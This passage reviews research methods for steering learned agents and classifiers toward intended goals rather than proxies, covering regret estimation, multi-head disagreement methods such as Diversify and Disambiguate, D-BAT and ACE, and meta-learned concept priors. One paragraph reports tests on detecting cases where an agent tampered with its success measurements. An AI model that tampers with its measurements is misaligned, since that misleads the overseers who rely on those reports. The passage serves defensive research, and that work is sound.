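The failure in Keys and Chests came from the estimates of regret. The training method used the agent's highest score so far on a level as its estimate of the best possible score there. When chests are scarce, an agent rarely gets a high score by chance, so the estimate is too low and the regret seems small. With these estimates, the method that edits levels did worse than ordinary training. When a program calculated the best score exactly, the same method worked at every share above zero in all three environments. Most real tasks have no such program. Researchers are actively working on better estimates, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

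When the initial training levels included no distinguishing levels, the methods usually couldn't create any, because the edits in the main experiments never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. With edits that could, the agent learned the intended goal even when it started with no distinguishing levels. Developers therefore don't have to know what the proxy is, but the level generator must be able to produce levels that separate it from the intended goal. The reward must also be correct on those levels, which is hard to ensure because developers may not have checked the reward in cases they haven't thought of. For example, if an engineer labels code with a subtle bug as correct, finding more such code and training on it with the same label would strengthen the wrong goal.

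### Learning several rules and choosing later

When developers have no labels for the separating cases, they can train a model to learn several rules and choose among them afterwards. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, used a network with several outputs, called heads, that share the earlier layers. Their method has three steps:

1. Train every head to give the correct answers on the labelled examples.
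2. At the same time, use unlabelled examples in which the features come apart, and train the heads to give statistically independent answers on them.
3. Ask a person to label a few of the examples on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets the most right.

They aimed for independence because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another relies on the same feature.

Suppose the unlabelled examples contain equal numbers of yellow lines, yellow gems, red lines and red gems. The rules "yellow" and "line" then disagree on half of the objects and are independent. AND and OR disagree on the same half, but they are not independent, because OR accepts everything that AND accepts. Two heads should therefore tend to learn the two single features, and neither would match an intended AND or OR. But developers could combine the heads' answers. For a permission, the system would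 act only if both heads answer yes, and for a prohibition it would refuse if either does. Lee and colleagues kept only one head, so they did not test this.

They tested the method on photographs of water birds and land birds. In training, the background always matched the type of bird. On the combination of bird and background where each model was least accurate, the chosen head got 82.4% right, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two models. On images that paired a digit with a car or truck, the head chosen for recognising vehicles got over 75% right, while standard methods did no better than chance.

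The method also needs few extra labels. On the bird photographs, it did better with four labels than two other methods did with 128. It was less successful on photographs of faces, where the correlation in training was incomplete. There it got 55% right on the hardest group, while another method got 81% with group labels for tuning and 41% without them.

Later work has found that these results depend heavily on the unlabelled examples. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the method with D-BAT, which trains models to disagree on every unlabelled example. Training for independence worked best when the two features were uncorrelated in those examples, and training for full disagreement worked best when the features always pointed to opposite answers. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when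 the examples did not match its best case. Using the second-best type of network or pre-training lowered accuracy by up to 20 points.

Benoit and colleagues also found no meaningful benefit from learning more than two rules. They proved that, even with almost twice as many rules as unlabelled examples, every pair of rules can disagree on at least half of the examples without any rule doing better than chance. Disagreement is therefore not enough unless the network also has an inductive bias towards features that people care about.

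Two rules aren't always enough, though. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, note that methods limited to two models would do poorly on their image collages, which contain four predictive signals. They train models to respond to different changes in the input, and allow only changes that could occur in natural images. They also stress that accuracy on data like the training set can't identify the right model, so someone must supply labels from new situations or knowledge about the task.

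A more recent method, ACE, needs less information about the unlabelled examples. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, train heads to disagree confidently only on the examples where they already disagree most. Developers have to specify a minimum for the share of unlabelled examples on which the features imply different labels. With a minimum of 10%, ACE beat the other methods when the true share was 10%, but became less accurate as the share rose. With a minimum of 50%, it was the best method when the share was 50% or more, but did poorly below that. Changes in the loss on held-out examples can help developers choose the minimum, but the researchers used test results to decide how large a change should count.

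Daniels and colleagues also tested whether ACE could tell real successes from cases where an agent had tampered with the measurements. In this test, a real success always had good measurements, so the heads only needed to disagree in one direction, with one rejecting some outcomes that the other accepted. The narrower head was the intended one, so nobody had to label extra examples to choose it. A method that looked for signs of tampering did best on both datasets, and ACE scored within 1% of it on one.

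Developers can use these methods without naming the features involved, but they need unlabelled examples in which features that occurred together in training appear separately, and some idea of how common such examples are. Even with these examples, the heads may disagree because of an irrelevant feature. An agent's developers may have no such examples before they deploy it, and the published tests are on classifiers, so it's unclear how well the methods would work for agents' goals.

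### Installing a preference in advance

Developers might also change a learner's inductive bias before it sees the ambiguous examples. Earlier training already does this to some extent. Brown and Young found that agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second goal that had none of them. Agents trained on a wider variety of features also later pursued a wider range of objects. If developers want an agent to require several features together, first rewarding it for each one separately is therefore risky, because the agent may keep valuing each feature on its own after the goal is narrowed.

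Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, deliberately gave a neural network a preference for certain rules. They drew 10,000 rules about objects with four features from Noah Goodman and colleagues' model of human concept learning, which writes each rule as a list of alternatives with conditions and favours short rules. For each rule, they briefly trained a copy of the network on up to 20 labelled objects, then had it classify all 16 possible objects. They adjusted the starting weights so that later copies would do better after the same brief training. This is called meta-learning, because the network gets better at learning a certain kind of rule.

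They then trained the network on nine objects from an old psychology experiment and compared its answers on all 16 objects with people's. The meta-trained network's answers accounted for 95% of the variation in people's answers, compared with none for the same network with random starting weights. But the network with random starting weights had barely learned anything, giving every object a 52% chance of belonging to the category, so the comparison doesn't show which rule it would have learned with more training.

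The installed preference was less reliable for rules that had rarely come up. In another experiment, the rule was "features three and four are both present or both absent", which takes a long formula to write in this format. The network's answers accounted for only 56% of the variation in people's answers. Under this rule, an object with none of the four features belongs in the category. People put it there 66% of the time, while the network gave it only a 14% chance of belonging.

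Marinescu and colleagues didn't test the network on an ambiguous choice between AND and OR, but the rules it trained on suggest which it would favor. To reproduce the original model's results, they had to require each rule to have at least one alternative and each alternative to have at least one condition. With this change, the earlier calculation gives A AND B a probability of 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12 and A OR B a probability of 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18. The model's odds in favor of AND fall from 5:1 to 3:2, so the network probably has at most a mild bias toward AND. Developers who wanted a stronger bias could sample more conjunctive rules for training, and for a prohibition they could sample more disjunctive ones.

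This approach requires the most knowledge about the features. Each feature was a separate input, and the researchers had to decide in advance which rules over these inputs should be more likely. They suggest that drawing more rules about shape could make a network pay more attention to shape, but that works only if developers already know that shape should matter. In a maze or a conversation, a network finds its own features, and a preference for joining the developers' features with AND might not carry over to the ones it finds.
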